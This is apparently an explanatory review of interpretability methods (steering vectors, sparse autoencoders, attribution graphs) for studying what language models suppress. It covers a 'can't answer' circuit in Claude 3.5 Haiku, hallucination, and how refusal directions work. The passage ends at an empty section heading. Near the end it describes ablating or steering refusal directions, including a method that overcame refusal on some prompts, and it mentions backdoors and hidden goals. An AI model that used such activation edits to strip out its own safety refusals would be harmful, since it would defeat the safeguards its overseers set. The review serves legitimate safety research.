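# Steering, sparse autoencoders and circuit analysis as ways to study what language models suppress

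## What counts as suppressed, and how the three methods work

A large language model is a neural network that continues text, one piece at a time. It can contain a fact, a goal, an ability or an interpretation of its own situation that never appears in its ordinary answers. Researchers call such content latent, hidden or suppressed, and they look for it inside the network with three families of methods. Steering changes the network's internal activity to see how the output changes. Sparse autoencoders split that activity into pieces that a person can label. Circuit analysis traces how parts of the network affect one another and, eventually, the answer.

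Behaviour alone rarely shows whether a model lacks knowledge or just doesn't express it. *The Geometry of Ignorance* (Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about unlearning, which is training meant to delete a subject from a model. A model that refuses a question may have lost the knowledge or may still have it, and a test based only on the model's answers counts both as success. Researchers could be sure a model lacked the knowledge only if it had been trained from scratch on text that provably leaves the subject out, which is far too expensive to do routinely. They therefore have to infer what a model knows from partial evidence, so it matters what each kind of evidence is based on.

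### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer receives text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or special characters, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. This list, called the residual stream, passes through a stack of layers. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) describes it as a shared memory that every layer reads from and adds to, and that no layer erases. The numbers for one token at one layer are an activation. Attention layers move information from one token's position to another's, and the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) between them work on each position separately.

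After the last layer, the network converts the stream into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary, and then turns these scores into probabilities for the next token. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that, because layers add to the stream, a logit is, up to a rescaling step, a sum of contributions from components throughout the network. One component may add two points to a token's logit and a later one may subtract three, but the output shows only the total.

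Training has two stages. Pretraining teaches the network to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant that answers questions, declines some of them and speaks about itself in a certain way. One source of suppressed content is the gap between the model's surface behaviour and what lies beneath it. Sawant and Krejčí note that post-training can produce good behaviour on the surface without guaranteeing anything about what is underneath.

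### Four things that go by the name

"Suppressed" covers at least four situations, which leave different traces in the network. These categories are provisional, and a real case may mix them.

Some content is active but unsaid: the network represents it while writing, but nothing carries it to the output. Outweighed content is active and does push towards the output, but a later part of the network pushes harder against it. Inhibited content would become active if an earlier part of the network didn't switch it off. Dormant content needs a trigger, such as a code phrase, and until then there may be nothing suppressing it. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) mentions the first and last of these: information that a model represents without exposing it, and backdoors, whose behaviour ordinary prompts may not bring out.

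When a model is told to avoid a topic, the unsaid and the outweighed are easy to confuse. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) told Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, to avoid a concept. They discarded the answers that named it and applied linear probes, simple classifiers that read activations without changing them, to the activations behind the rest. The probes detected the concept more strongly than in matched prompts that never raised it. At the last token, the difference peaked in the first four layers (0.28 in layer 3, on the probe's scale from 0 to 1) and shrank in later ones. Ramnauth and Scassellati read this as a possible sign that later layers weaken what early layers build.

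Some of that early peak must come from the network processing its prompt, since the prompt names the banned concept. Ramnauth and Scassellati also tried a ban that described the concept without naming it, and the concept still stood out, most strongly at layer 32 (0.53). But a description also evokes the concept, so this control rules out little beyond an effect of the word itself. Sawant and Krejčí also note that, in general, detecting information with a probe does not show that the network uses it.

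Inhibited and dormant content are harder to identify because the feature that would represent either one has zero activation on a given prompt, and so does the feature for something the model never learned.

### Steering

Steering usually starts from contrastive pairs, each of them two texts that differ in one respect. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, took multiple-choice questions and appended one of two answer letters. One question asks the model to agree to a change that would make its language more slangy; answer A consents and answer B does not. Everything before the letter is identical, so the activations at the letter should differ mainly in whether the model consents. Call the activations for answers that display a behaviour h⁺, and those for answers that display its opposite h⁻. At one chosen layer, the steering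 vector is the difference between the averages:

v = mean(h⁺) − mean(h⁻)

While the model generates text, the researcher adds a multiple of this vector to the activation at the same layer, for every token after the prompt:

h ← h + αv

A positive α pushes towards the behaviour and a negative α away from it.

Averaging over many pairs reduces the noise from any single pair. For example, the letter A affects the activations, and this effect cancels only if A labels the answer showing the behaviour about as often as B does. Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, therefore advise shuffling the order of the answers. Earlier work used single pairs, but Panickssery and colleagues used hundreds, and *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) still adopts their difference of means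 as the simple and well-supported method.

The method's effect depends on the behaviour. On 50 held-out questions about corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, adding the vector at layer 13 of Llama 2 13B Chat raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83, while subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. For sycophancy, the tendency to flatter the user, the same procedure had almost no effect. The average probability of the sycophantic answer started at 0.63 and fell slightly whether Panickssery and colleagues added or subtracted the vector. Larger values of α also degraded the text in open-ended answers, so the researchers kept α within a moderate range.

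Removing a direction is steering too. Let d be a vector of length one. The product h·d measures how far the activation extends along d, and subtracting that much of d leaves nothing along it:

h ← h − (h·d)d

Removing the part of h = (3, 4) that lies along d = (1, 0) leaves (0, 4). Interpretability researchers call this ablation. They also use the word for replacing a component's whole output with zeros, or with its average over many texts. Heimersheim and Nanda slightly prefer the average, because zero is not a special value for the network.

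Both formulas assume the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a concept is a direction in the space of activations and that distance along that direction is the concept's strength. Wehner and colleagues list alternative hypotheses in which concepts form clusters, circles or curved surfaces. If one of those holds for some concept, moving activations in a straight line will capture it badly. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) states that nobody knows precisely why steering works. Steering can also be unreliable, and *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) studies its failures.

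When steering is used to control behaviour, a vector only has to produce the wanted output. Steering-based probing uses steering as an experiment to find out what a model contains, so the wanted output is not enough. Suppose a researcher adds a vector for "I have a secret goal" and the model then describes a secret goal. The vector may have released something that was already there or supplied it, and the output can look the same in both cases.

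To build a steering vector for a secret from a contrastive pair, the researcher has to know roughly what the secret is. Otherwise, the researcher has to steer along something more general, such as honesty or refusal, and hope that the model reveals the secret.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) removes the need to choose a concept in advance. It learns a large dictionary of directions from the activations, and the researcher works out afterwards what they mean. The dictionary uses directions instead of single neurons because most neurons respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation for this is superposition, the idea that a network can store more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are almost at right angles. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) names superposition and the linear representation hypothesis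 as the basis of its work on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. If both hypotheses are wrong, there is little reason to expect a dictionary of directions to match anything in the network.

An SAE is itself a small network in two stages. The encoder takes an activation x and gives each feature i a strength:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ·x + bᵢ)

Here wᵢ and bᵢ are learned numbers, and ReLU turns negative values into zero and leaves positive ones alone. The decoder then tries to rebuild x as a constant plus a sum of feature directions dᵢ, each multiplied by its strength:

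x̂ = c + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Training minimises the average, over a great many activations, of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term penalizes feature strengths, driving most of them to zero on most inputs. It includes the length ‖dᵢ‖ because training could otherwise shrink every strength and lengthen every direction to match, which would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction or making any feature active on fewer inputs.

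The constant λ sets the relative weight of the two terms. A high λ gives short descriptions that lose detail, while a low λ gives faithful reconstructions from many overlapping features, which are harder to read. According to *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, most newer designs aim for better reconstruction at the same sparsity. *Position* (2025), which argues for using SAEs to discover unknown concepts, describes an alternative that drops the sparsity penalty and keeps only the K strongest features.

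Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each token. Together they explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so the dictionaries could be missing up to 35%. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the features never activated in a sample of ten million tokens.

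A feature is identified only by a number until someone labels it. Researchers usually collect the texts that activate it most strongly and look for what they share. For example, one feature in the largest dictionary responds to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. Templeton and colleagues then checked the labels in two ways. They had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate from 0 to 3 how well the label fitted the texts on which the feature was active, and they changed the feature's strength to see whether the output changed accordingly. Because there are millions of features, language models have to write the labels as well. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes a common scoring scheme in which a model drafts a description from examples and then uses it to predict which unseen texts will activate the feature. The score is the share of correct predictions.

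Such a score concerns when a feature is active, but Wehner and colleagues cite evidence that the contexts in which a feature activates do not always predict its effect. They also point out that an SAE may not have a feature for the concept an engineer wants, such as honesty. Claude 3 Sonnet has features for deception and power-seeking, but Templeton and colleagues warn against inferring much from their presence, since knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things.

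Unsaid and outweighed content should therefore appear in an SAE's read-out if the dictionary has an entry for it. For inhibited content, any entry should read zero, at least at the layer where the inhibition has already taken effect.

### Circuit analysis

In circuit analysis, researchers try to find the components that cause an output and work out how they affect one another. They often begin with the logit lens, a quick, non-causal check. They feed the residual stream from a middle layer straight into the final read-out, skipping the remaining layers, and see which words score highest. A word that ranks near the top in the middle of the network but far down at the end is a candidate for outweighed content. This method assumes that middle layers already represent information in the format the last layer uses. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) classes the logit lens as a correlational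 tool, in contrast to activation patching, which tests causes.

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate patching with a factual prompt. A model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". To find where it handles the landmark, a researcher runs the prompt "The Louvre is in" and saves the internal activations. The researcher then runs the Colosseum prompt, overwrites one component's activations with the saved ones, and measures how far the logits move from "Rome" towards "Paris". Repeating this for each component shows where the landmark matters. The result depends on the choice of prompts. Replacing the Louvre prompt with an Italian sentence about the Colosseum would show which components handle the prompt's language instead of the landmark.

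The direction of copying also matters. Copying activations from a run that shows a behaviour into one that does not tests whether those activations are enough to restore it. Copying in the other direction tests whether the behaviour needs them. If an output requires two components together, restoring only one does nothing, but breaking either one destroys the output. If either component is enough by itself, restoring one brings the output back, and breaking only one leaves it intact.

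Suppose either of two gates can block an answer. A researcher looking for the inhibitor who removes them one at a time will see no change and may conclude that neither matters. Heimersheim and Nanda describe something similar in real networks, where backup components take over part of the work (about 70% in one study) when the main component fails. They also report attention heads that consistently push against the right answer, which may be what a researcher studying suppression wants to find. Heimersheim and Nanda consider how to count such heads an unsolved question.

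*Causal Abstraction* (2023) notes that some papers use "activation patching" to include ablation, and others use it to include operations closer to steering. Testing every patch is slow in large models, so researchers use gradients to estimate the effect of each patch and then measure the promising ones exactly. No single result proves a circuit. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) asks for four results together: patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler substitute preserves it, and the effect carries over to new examples.

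Patching works on components as they come, and those components have the same mixed meanings as neurons. A more recent approach replaces part of the network with readable features first. The tool is the transcoder, a relative of the SAE. An SAE takes in an activation and rebuilds that same activation. A transcoder takes in what an MLP layer reads and predicts what the layer will write, so its features stand in for a step of computation. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a version that spans layers. At layer ℓ the features read the residual stream x(ℓ):

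a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ) x(ℓ))

JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero, and E(ℓ) is a learned matrix. The prediction for what the MLP at layer ℓ writes combines the features of that layer and of all the layers beneath it:

ŷ(ℓ) = Σ D(k→ℓ) a(k), summed over all layers k up to ℓ

Training again balances prediction error against a penalty on active features. Replacing all the MLPs with the transcoder gives a "replacement model". The largest one that Ameisen and colleagues built for a small 18-layer network predicted the same next token as the original on half of their test prompts.

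Half is too low for a faithful account of any one answer, so they correct the replacement for each prompt in turn. At every point where the features miss part of the original activation, they add the missing part back as an "error node", a lump that nobody can interpret. They also freeze two things at the values they had in the original run: the attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws from each other position, and the divisors with which the network rescales its activations. After that the corrected model reproduces the original output exactly on this prompt, and the features act on one another by simple addition. The effect of a source feature s on a target t is

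A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the strength of the source and w(s→t) is the weight of the connection through the frozen network. The input to any feature, before its threshold, is the sum of the arrows that lead into it.

These nodes and arrows form an attribution graph. A full graph can have millions of arrows, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it. Their default settings cut the number of nodes about tenfold and keep roughly 80% of the behaviour explained. The open-source package *circuit-tracer* now computes these graphs for other models that have transcoders.

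In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. Given "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". The graph has a path from Dallas features to Texas features, which combine with features for capitals to favour "Austin". Because a graph describes the replacement model, Lindsey and colleagues treat it as a hypothesis about the real model and test it on that model. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". They estimate that the graphs give satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they try.

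Because the method freezes attention patterns, the graph shows what information moved between positions but not why the model attended to those positions. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War. The graph traces the answer "B" to features on the letter B, but omits the step in which the network identified 1945 as correct. If a model avoids a subject by failing to attend to the relevant words, this kind of graph would not show the avoidance either.

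The other restriction, that an attribution graph contains only active features, is more serious for studying suppression. Under the arrow formula, when an inhibitor has driven a feature to zero, a(s) is zero, and so is every arrow leading out of the feature. The feature drops off the graph, along with the arrow from the inhibitor to it. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that a feature being inactive may be the key to a response. To look for such features, they compared pairs of prompts, one naming someone the model knows and the other an invented person, and examined features active in at least one of the two. They also suggest a wider search for features that are "one ablation away" from activity.

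### Three small models

A toy example with invented numbers shows how the methods differ. Each model has a gate G, a feature S that represents a secret, and a "reveal" score. The model outputs the secret if the score is above zero. On the example prompt, G has an activation of 2.

In model A, the secret is active at S = 3 and the gate acts on the output, so the score is 2S − 4G − 1. In model B, the gate acts earlier, on the secret itself, so S = ReLU(3 − 2G) and the score is 2S − 1. Model C is built like B but has no secret, so S = ReLU(0 − 2G). In the terms above, A has outweighed content, B has inhibited content, and C has nothing to suppress.

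| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| S on this prompt | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Score on this prompt | −3 | −1 | −1 |
| Score after adding 3 to S | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Score after removing the gate | 5 | 5 | −1 |

None of the three models outputs the secret. An SAE trained on the activations detects it only in A, where S = 3. The SAE's read-outs for B and C are identical, with the gate active and the secret at zero.

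Steering towards the secret ends the silence in every case. Adding 3 to S raises the score to 5 in both B and C, although C has no secret. In C, the researcher has supplied the secret. A positive result from adding a vector can therefore occur even when there was no secret, and a larger α would strengthen the effect without ruling this out.

Removing the gate does separate B from C. In B, setting G to zero lets the 3 through, so S becomes 3 and the score rises to 5. In C, the gate was blocking nothing, so the score stays at −1. The researcher has to remove the gate before the layer that computes S, because after that layer S is already zero in B and the score does not change.

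The default attribution graph for model A has two arrows into the score, +6 from the secret and −8 from the gate, which fairly represents what happened. The graphs for B and C have neither arrow. A researcher who suspects S can add it to the graph by hand, which distinguishes the two models, since S has inputs of +3 and −4 in B but only −4 in C. Patching can also distinguish them if the gate is off on some other prompt. Copying S from that run into this one inserts a value of 3 in B and 0 in C, because the value is computed by the model rather than chosen by the researcher.

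Gate removal would not reveal a dormant secret. Let S = ReLU(3T), where T is a trigger that this prompt lacks, and let the score be 2S − 1. S is zero and has no gate to remove, so the score stays at −1, as in C. Only the trigger, or an intervention that imitates it, changes the score.

Real gates are also less tidy than G. Suppose model C used A's rule for the score, but with a constant of +1 instead of −1. The score would be −7 with the gate on and +1 with it removed, so removing the gate would make the model start to answer even though S was still zero. It would be making something up. Anyone who removes a gate and gets an answer therefore still has to check that the answer is right. This is easiest in a model organism, a model that researchers have trained to have a known secret or flaw, because they can compare the answer with what they put in.

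## The default "I can't answer" reply in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Claude 3.5 Haiku has a gate like those in the toy models, but nobody planted this one, and it operates in ordinary conversations. Lindsey and colleagues came across it by asking about Michael Batkin, a person they had made up. When given the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" to continue, the model supplied pickleball, but when asked the same question in a chat, it apologised and said it could find no definitive record of such a sports figure.

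The guess is expected from pretraining, because a sentence with that opening nearly always ends in the name of a sport. Post-training discourages guessing when the model speaks as an assistant, so Lindsey and colleagues looked for whatever part of the network suppresses the guess.

### Michael Batkin and Michael Jordan

Lindsey and colleagues computed an attribution graph for "I", the first token of the apology. In one path, features for sports activate features that promote the name of some sport, which leads towards a guess. A parallel path outweighs this one and centres on what they call "can't answer" features, which are active in texts where an assistant disputes the premise of a question or says it lacks the information.

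The "can't answer" group receives input from two sources. The first is a set of features that are active in almost any exchange between a human and an assistant, so the push towards declining is present whatever the user asks. The second is a group of "unknown name" features, which receive input from the tokens of Batkin's name and from a general feature for first names. A name apparently counts as unfamiliar until something else in the network overrides that, and neither source seems to involve a failed search for facts about Batkin.

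To find what overrides the default, Lindsey and colleagues asked the model which sport Michael Jordan plays. It answered "Basketball", and two paths promoted that answer, one specific to Jordan and one triggered by the word "sport". The researchers centred this second graph on the "can't answer" features, which were now weak or inactive. Features for Michael Jordan inhibit these features directly. The Jordan features also activate a group of "known answer" features, which respond to questions about people and things the model probably knows and also inhibit the "can't answer" features.

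The circuit therefore suppresses different things on the two prompts. With Batkin, the guess is outweighed content, because the features that promote a sport are active but have less effect on the output than those that promote the apology. The apology is inhibited content with Jordan, since the features that would produce it have been driven close to zero.

The switch is partial. Lindsey and colleagues report each group's activation as a percentage of the higher of its values in the two unmodified runs. The "known answer" group is at 100% for Jordan and still at 28% for Batkin. The other two groups are at 100% for Batkin and at 10% or less for Jordan.

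### Raising and lowering the features

If this account is right, changing the activation of any of the three groups should change the reply. The table shows the results. Each change is a multiple of the group's normal activation, and each percentage is the probability of the model's next token.

| Features changed | Question about Batkin | Question about Jordan |
|---|---|---|
| None | apology, 99.7% | "Basketball", 99.9% |
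| "Can't answer" | lowered to −10×: "Chess", 39% | raised to +20×: apology, 54%; "Basketball", 34% |
| "Known answer" | raised to +5×: "Chess", 51%; apology, 9% | lowered to −20×: words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
| "Unknown name" | lowered to −20×: "Chess", 88% | raised to +20×: "Basketball", 99% |

Five of the six interventions turn out as the graph predicts. In the Batkin column, suppressing the default "I can't answer" reply also led the model to make up an answer, since Batkin doesn't exist and the model had no knowledge of his sport to reveal.

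The last cell is the exception. Raising the "unknown name" features twentyfold left the "can't answer" features at 8% and the reply unchanged, and stronger steering broke the model before it produced a refusal. Perhaps the Jordan features keep inhibiting the "can't answer" features no matter how unfamiliar the name is made to seem. Lindsey and colleagues don't settle on an explanation, but they take this result and the very high strengths that most of the interventions needed as a sign that they have found only part of the mechanism.

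Those strengths affect how far the table can be trusted. The "known answer" group is naturally at 28% on one question and 100% on the other, but the mildest change to it in the table sets it to 500%. Negative settings are even further from normal operation, because a feature's activation never falls below zero on its own.

The changes in the replies are better evidence than the changes in other features. During each intervention, Lindsey and colleagues held activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so direct effects between features before that layer agree with the graph automatically. They therefore treat the effect on the model's output as the most important check. They also settled their labels and groupings before running the interventions, which at least rules out relabelling a group to suit its effect.

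### A familiar name without the facts

The circuit suggests how some hallucinations (fluent false statements) could arise. If the model recognises a name but doesn't know the fact the user wants, recognition alone might switch off the default "I can't answer" reply.

Lindsey and colleagues tested this by asking the model for paper titles. When they asked for one by Josh Batson, a co-author of the study, the model declined, and its "known answer" features were inactive. When they raised those features to five times their normal activation, the model described Batson as a researcher with several papers but still didn't name one. At fifteen times, it called him an American author and credited him with a work on business ethics called "The Batson Principle".

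When asked the same question about Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher, the model answered wrongly without any steering. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. Several of the "known answer" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and inhibited the "unknown name" and "can't answer" groups. When the researchers set the "known answer" features to −10×, those two groups rose from 16% or less to 57% and 80%, and the model eventually declined to answer. Its refusal still mentioned Karpathy's "numerous influential papers".

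In one of the longer replies printed with these tests, the model gives the ImageNet title, then partly retracts it and offers "Deep Visual-Semantic Alignments for Generating Image Descriptions", which Karpathy did write. So the model had some of the relevant facts, but with the default switched off, it gave a wrong title that fitted Karpathy's field before a right one.

Lindsey and colleagues hesitate to call this self-knowledge. The circuit separates familiar from unfamiliar names, and the model may just be estimating from the name what information it is likely to have.

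Familiarity with a name doesn't explain every hallucination. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) reports on a task in which models choose between two named scientists. In every model setting, they erred less often when the wrong candidate was the more famous one, which is the opposite of what we would expect if fame itself misled them. The error rate fell from 13.5% to 8.2% for one GPT setting and from 34.2% to 17.4% for one Claude setting. The paper attributes the errors to learned associations between a person and particular institutions, awards or fields. This doesn't contradict the Karpathy case, since choosing between two names is a different task from deciding whether to answer at all. Recognition of Karpathy's name would explain why the model gave a title at all, and an association between him and deep learning would explain why it picked that one.

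### What features showed without the links

Four months before the Haiku study, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found features for known and unknown names using sparse autoencoders. They asked Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google, about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. For every SAE feature at the last token of the name, they then computed a separation score:

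s = (share of unknown entities on which the feature is active) − (share of known entities on which it is active)

The researchers looked for a feature that scored well on all four kinds of entity, then reversed the subtraction to find one for known entities. The best "unknown" feature responds to "Michael Joordan" and to the film "20 Angry Men", while the best "known" feature responds to "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men".

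Ferrando and colleagues used SAEs trained on the base version of Gemma 2 2B, before any training as an assistant, to find features for "known" and "unknown" entities. Steering the chat version with the "unknown" feature made it decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities and, in one example, a question about a well-known basketball player. Steering with the "known" feature made it invent facts about a non-existent player it would otherwise have declined to discuss. They infer that post-training reused an existing mechanism.

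The links in the Haiku graphs suggest that the model apologises by default and a familiar name prevents it, rather than that the model answers by default and an unfamiliar name triggers an apology. The "can't answer" features receive input from the chat format itself, and the "known answer" features have negative links to them. The evidence described so far fits both designs, because a feature that is active on unknown names and promotes declining could appear in either.

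Lindsey and colleagues labeled some of Haiku's features "unknown name" because of their links within the circuit. Judging only by the texts that activate them, these features respond to last names in general.

A steering vector for declining would have missed most of this. Judging by the table, adding a vector made from questions that Haiku declines and questions it answers would probably make it apologise when asked about Jordan, and subtracting the vector would probably make it name a sport for Batkin. The experiment would show that something inside the model controls declining, and roughly at which layer, but not that declining is the default or what normally turns it off. The Karpathy error would look like a question on which the vector happened to be weak, for no evident reason.

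The Haiku graphs take attention patterns as given, so they could not have shown one effect reported in the earlier study. In Gemma 2 2B, certain late attention heads fetch facts from the last token of a name, and they attend to it more when the entity is known. Steering with the "unknown" feature reduced that attention even for known entities, so the feature may block the retrieval of facts as well as promote an apology.

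### Does the model use these features?

Steering is a strong intervention, so a feature that can force a behaviour may play little part in producing it normally. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested this on the two features that Ferrando and colleagues had published for Gemma 2 2B. They first confirmed the earlier findings that the features separate known from unknown entities and that strong steering with the "unknown" feature makes the model decline.

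Then they kept to values that the features take on real questions. They paired each question about an unknown entity with a matching one about a known entity, copied the feature's value from the first into the second, and measured how much more often the model declined:

ρ = (increase in declining after the copy) / (natural difference in declining between the two kinds of question)

As an invented example, suppose a model declines 60% of questions about unknown entities and 10% of those about known ones. If copying the value raises the 10% to 15%, then ρ is 5/50, or 0.1. For a feature that raised it to 60%, ρ would be 1.

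Copying natural values of either published feature transferred only a small fraction of the difference. The "unknown" feature affected whether the model declined only when Che and Li pushed it beyond its natural range. The test can detect effects at natural values, since a separate direction for refusing instructions had one.

The problem might be the SAE rather than the idea, so Che and Li also tested plain directions, each the difference between the average activations for known and unknown entities. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying in the direction's natural value produced much of the declining to answer, but removing it from questions about unknown entities changed little. In Gemma, removing it had more effect, and copying it in had little. They conclude that each result holds only for the representation and the edit tested. They also mention a replication by Vicentino on Qwen, a family of Chinese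 open models, in which steering a single feature did not improve calibration and ablating several at once increased hallucination.

This weakens the usual reading of the Gemma results. It doesn't test Haiku, where the circuit consists of groups of features rather than a single feature, but it does point to a gap in the Haiku evidence. Every change in the table is at least five times normal activation, so none shows what the features do at normal strength. Copying the "known answer" activations from the Jordan question into the Batkin question, at their natural strength, would be a fairer test of whether they suppress the apology in normal use.

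The default may also vary between models. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026), which measures how well models recognise names, found that models refuse less often when they recognise a name better. But some of the models tested never refused and always produced a confident biography. If those models have a default refusal, it has no visible effect on this task.

### Where attribution graphs fail

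Lindsey and colleagues' graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter. They present these cases as proof that a mechanism exists in particular examples, and make no claim about how common it is. They also simplified the diagrams by hand, using their own judgement to group related features.

The method works poorly on some prompts. Each graph explains one output token, so when an answer's reasoning spreads over several sentences, it is unclear which token to trace. The researchers had not scaled the method beyond prompts of about a hundred tokens, and because tracing loses information at every step, it handles long chains of internal reasoning worst. Even the published graphs contain sizeable contributions from error nodes, which represent the parts of the computation that the method can't interpret. These can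 dominate a graph when the prompt concerns something obscure, because the transcoder is less likely to have learned features for it. This limits the method's use for studying unfamiliar names, although here the general features for names and for declining were enough.

In a later post on replications by several research groups, Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and their co-authors add that a graph shows how a model handled one prompt, not the general procedure behind it. The Jordan graph, for instance, can't establish that Haiku treats every famous name the same way. Researchers would have to compare many graphs to find that out.

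The most visible progress has been on the limitation that attention patterns are frozen. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability tools, now offers a version of circuit tracing from the OpenMOSS group that also covers attention.

Inactive features are still harder to study. Lindsey and colleagues list "why does the model not do X?" among the questions their method handles poorly, and why the Jordan reply contains no apology is one such question. They were able to answer it by comparing the Jordan prompt with the Batkin one, but such a comparison isn't possible when a model suppresses a behaviour on every prompt anyone has tried.

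## Refusals and politically censored answers

When a model refuses a harmful request, it often has the information it withholds, whereas Haiku has no answer to withhold when it apologises for not knowing Michael Batkin's sport. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction in the residual stream mediates refusal in chat models. Their finding did not explain what the direction consists of or how it changes an answer several layers later.

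### How a refusal vector reaches the answer

*What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) traces the effect of refusal vectors through three small open models, Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. Ordinary activation patching compares two prompts and measures one output token. But in this study both runs use the same prompt and differ only in whether the vector is present, and a refusal is many tokens long.

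The researchers therefore extended patching across the whole answer. They feed the answer that the steered model wrote, token by token, to the network with and without the vector. At each position they measure

m = logit(token the steered model prefers) − logit(token the unsteered model prefers)

The method then uses gradients to estimate how much each connection between components contributes to m. It averages the scores over the positions where the two versions prefer different tokens.

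The connections with the highest scores form a circuit, C. To test it, the researchers steer the model but reset every connection outside C to its unsteered value:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

M is the whole steered network and ∅ is the unsteered one. Suppose m is −4 without the vector and 6 with it. A circuit that brings m to 4.5 recovers 8.5 of the 10 points, so its faithfulness is 0.85. In each of the three models, 8% to 11% of the connections were enough to reach that faithfulness, and the remaining connections recovered almost nothing on their own.

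In Gemma and Llama, Cheng and colleagues compared three ways of making the steering vector. One was the usual difference of means, and the other two trained the vector, either to make the wanted answers more likely or to favour them over unwanted ones. The vectors point in rather different directions, with cosine similarities of 0.10 to 0.42 (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). Yet their circuits overlapped by about 90% or more. A circuit found with one vector also carried most of the effect of the others, while a random circuit twice the size recovered less than 10% of the effect.

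This is good evidence that different vectors can work through the same parts of a network. But it covers only one layer per model, and the vectors aren't fully independent, because the training data for the two learned ones included answers the model generated while steered with the difference-of-means vector.

### What attention heads copy, and where they look

An attention head has two circuits that researchers can study separately. The query-key (QK) circuit determines how much the head attends to each earlier position. It compares the current position with the earlier ones and assigns them weights that sum to one. The output-value (OV) circuit determines what the head copies from those positions into the residual stream. In "The Colosseum is in", the QK circuit might put most of the weight on "Colosseum", and the OV circuit might then copy information about Rome.

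To separate the two, Cheng and colleagues ran the model without the vector, saved the attention weights, and used them in the steered run at every step. They did the same with the values that the heads copy. They also subtracted the vector from the inputs to the values and to the MLPs. The table shows how much of the steering effect was lost, averaged over the three models and over steering towards and away from refusal.

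| Change to the steered run | Average loss | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights frozen (QK) | 8.83% | 3–15% |
| Values frozen (OV) | 64% | 47–96% |
| Vector removed from the input to the values | 47% | 17–86% |
| Vector removed from the input to the MLPs | 45.17% | 23–76% |

The vector therefore acts mostly through what the heads copy and hardly at all through where they look. Some algebra makes this less surprising. Let A be a head's attention weights from one position and W its OV matrix, and leave aside a rescaling step. Steering adds the same vector s at every position j, so the head writes

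Σ Aⱼ(hⱼ + αs)W = Σ AⱼhⱼW + αsW

When steering adds the same vector at every position, the vector's contribution to an attention head's output doesn't depend on the attention weights, because they sum to one. An ordinary refusal has no identical vector at every position, so it could depend on the attention weights much more than a steered refusal does.

Cheng and colleagues also applied the logit lens to the term sW. When they read one of the learned Gemma vectors directly, they got only unrelated fragments, including the Italian word for "disambiguation". Passing the same vector through individual heads gave words such as "prohibition", "forbidding" and "integrity". They picked these words from each head's top 20, so the lists look tidier than the raw output. One head counteracted the others, and its output made sense only with the sign reversed.

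Most of a vector's numbers can be removed without losing most of its effect. The researchers used the gradients from patching to choose which numbers to keep and set the rest to zero, which was about 85% of them in Gemma, 88% in Qwen and 96% in Llama. But removing 40% at random also did little damage, which suggests that many of the numbers carry the same signal.

The components may be redundant too, so a circuit that is sufficient for steering refusal isn't always the only one that works. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, a 2026 paper on four models, identified a small set of sufficient components and then steered only the others. This had almost no effect in Gemma 2 2B and Phi-4 Mini, but it overcame refusal on 17.8% of prompts in a Mistral model and 34.6% in Qwen3 4B.

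### Features inside the direction

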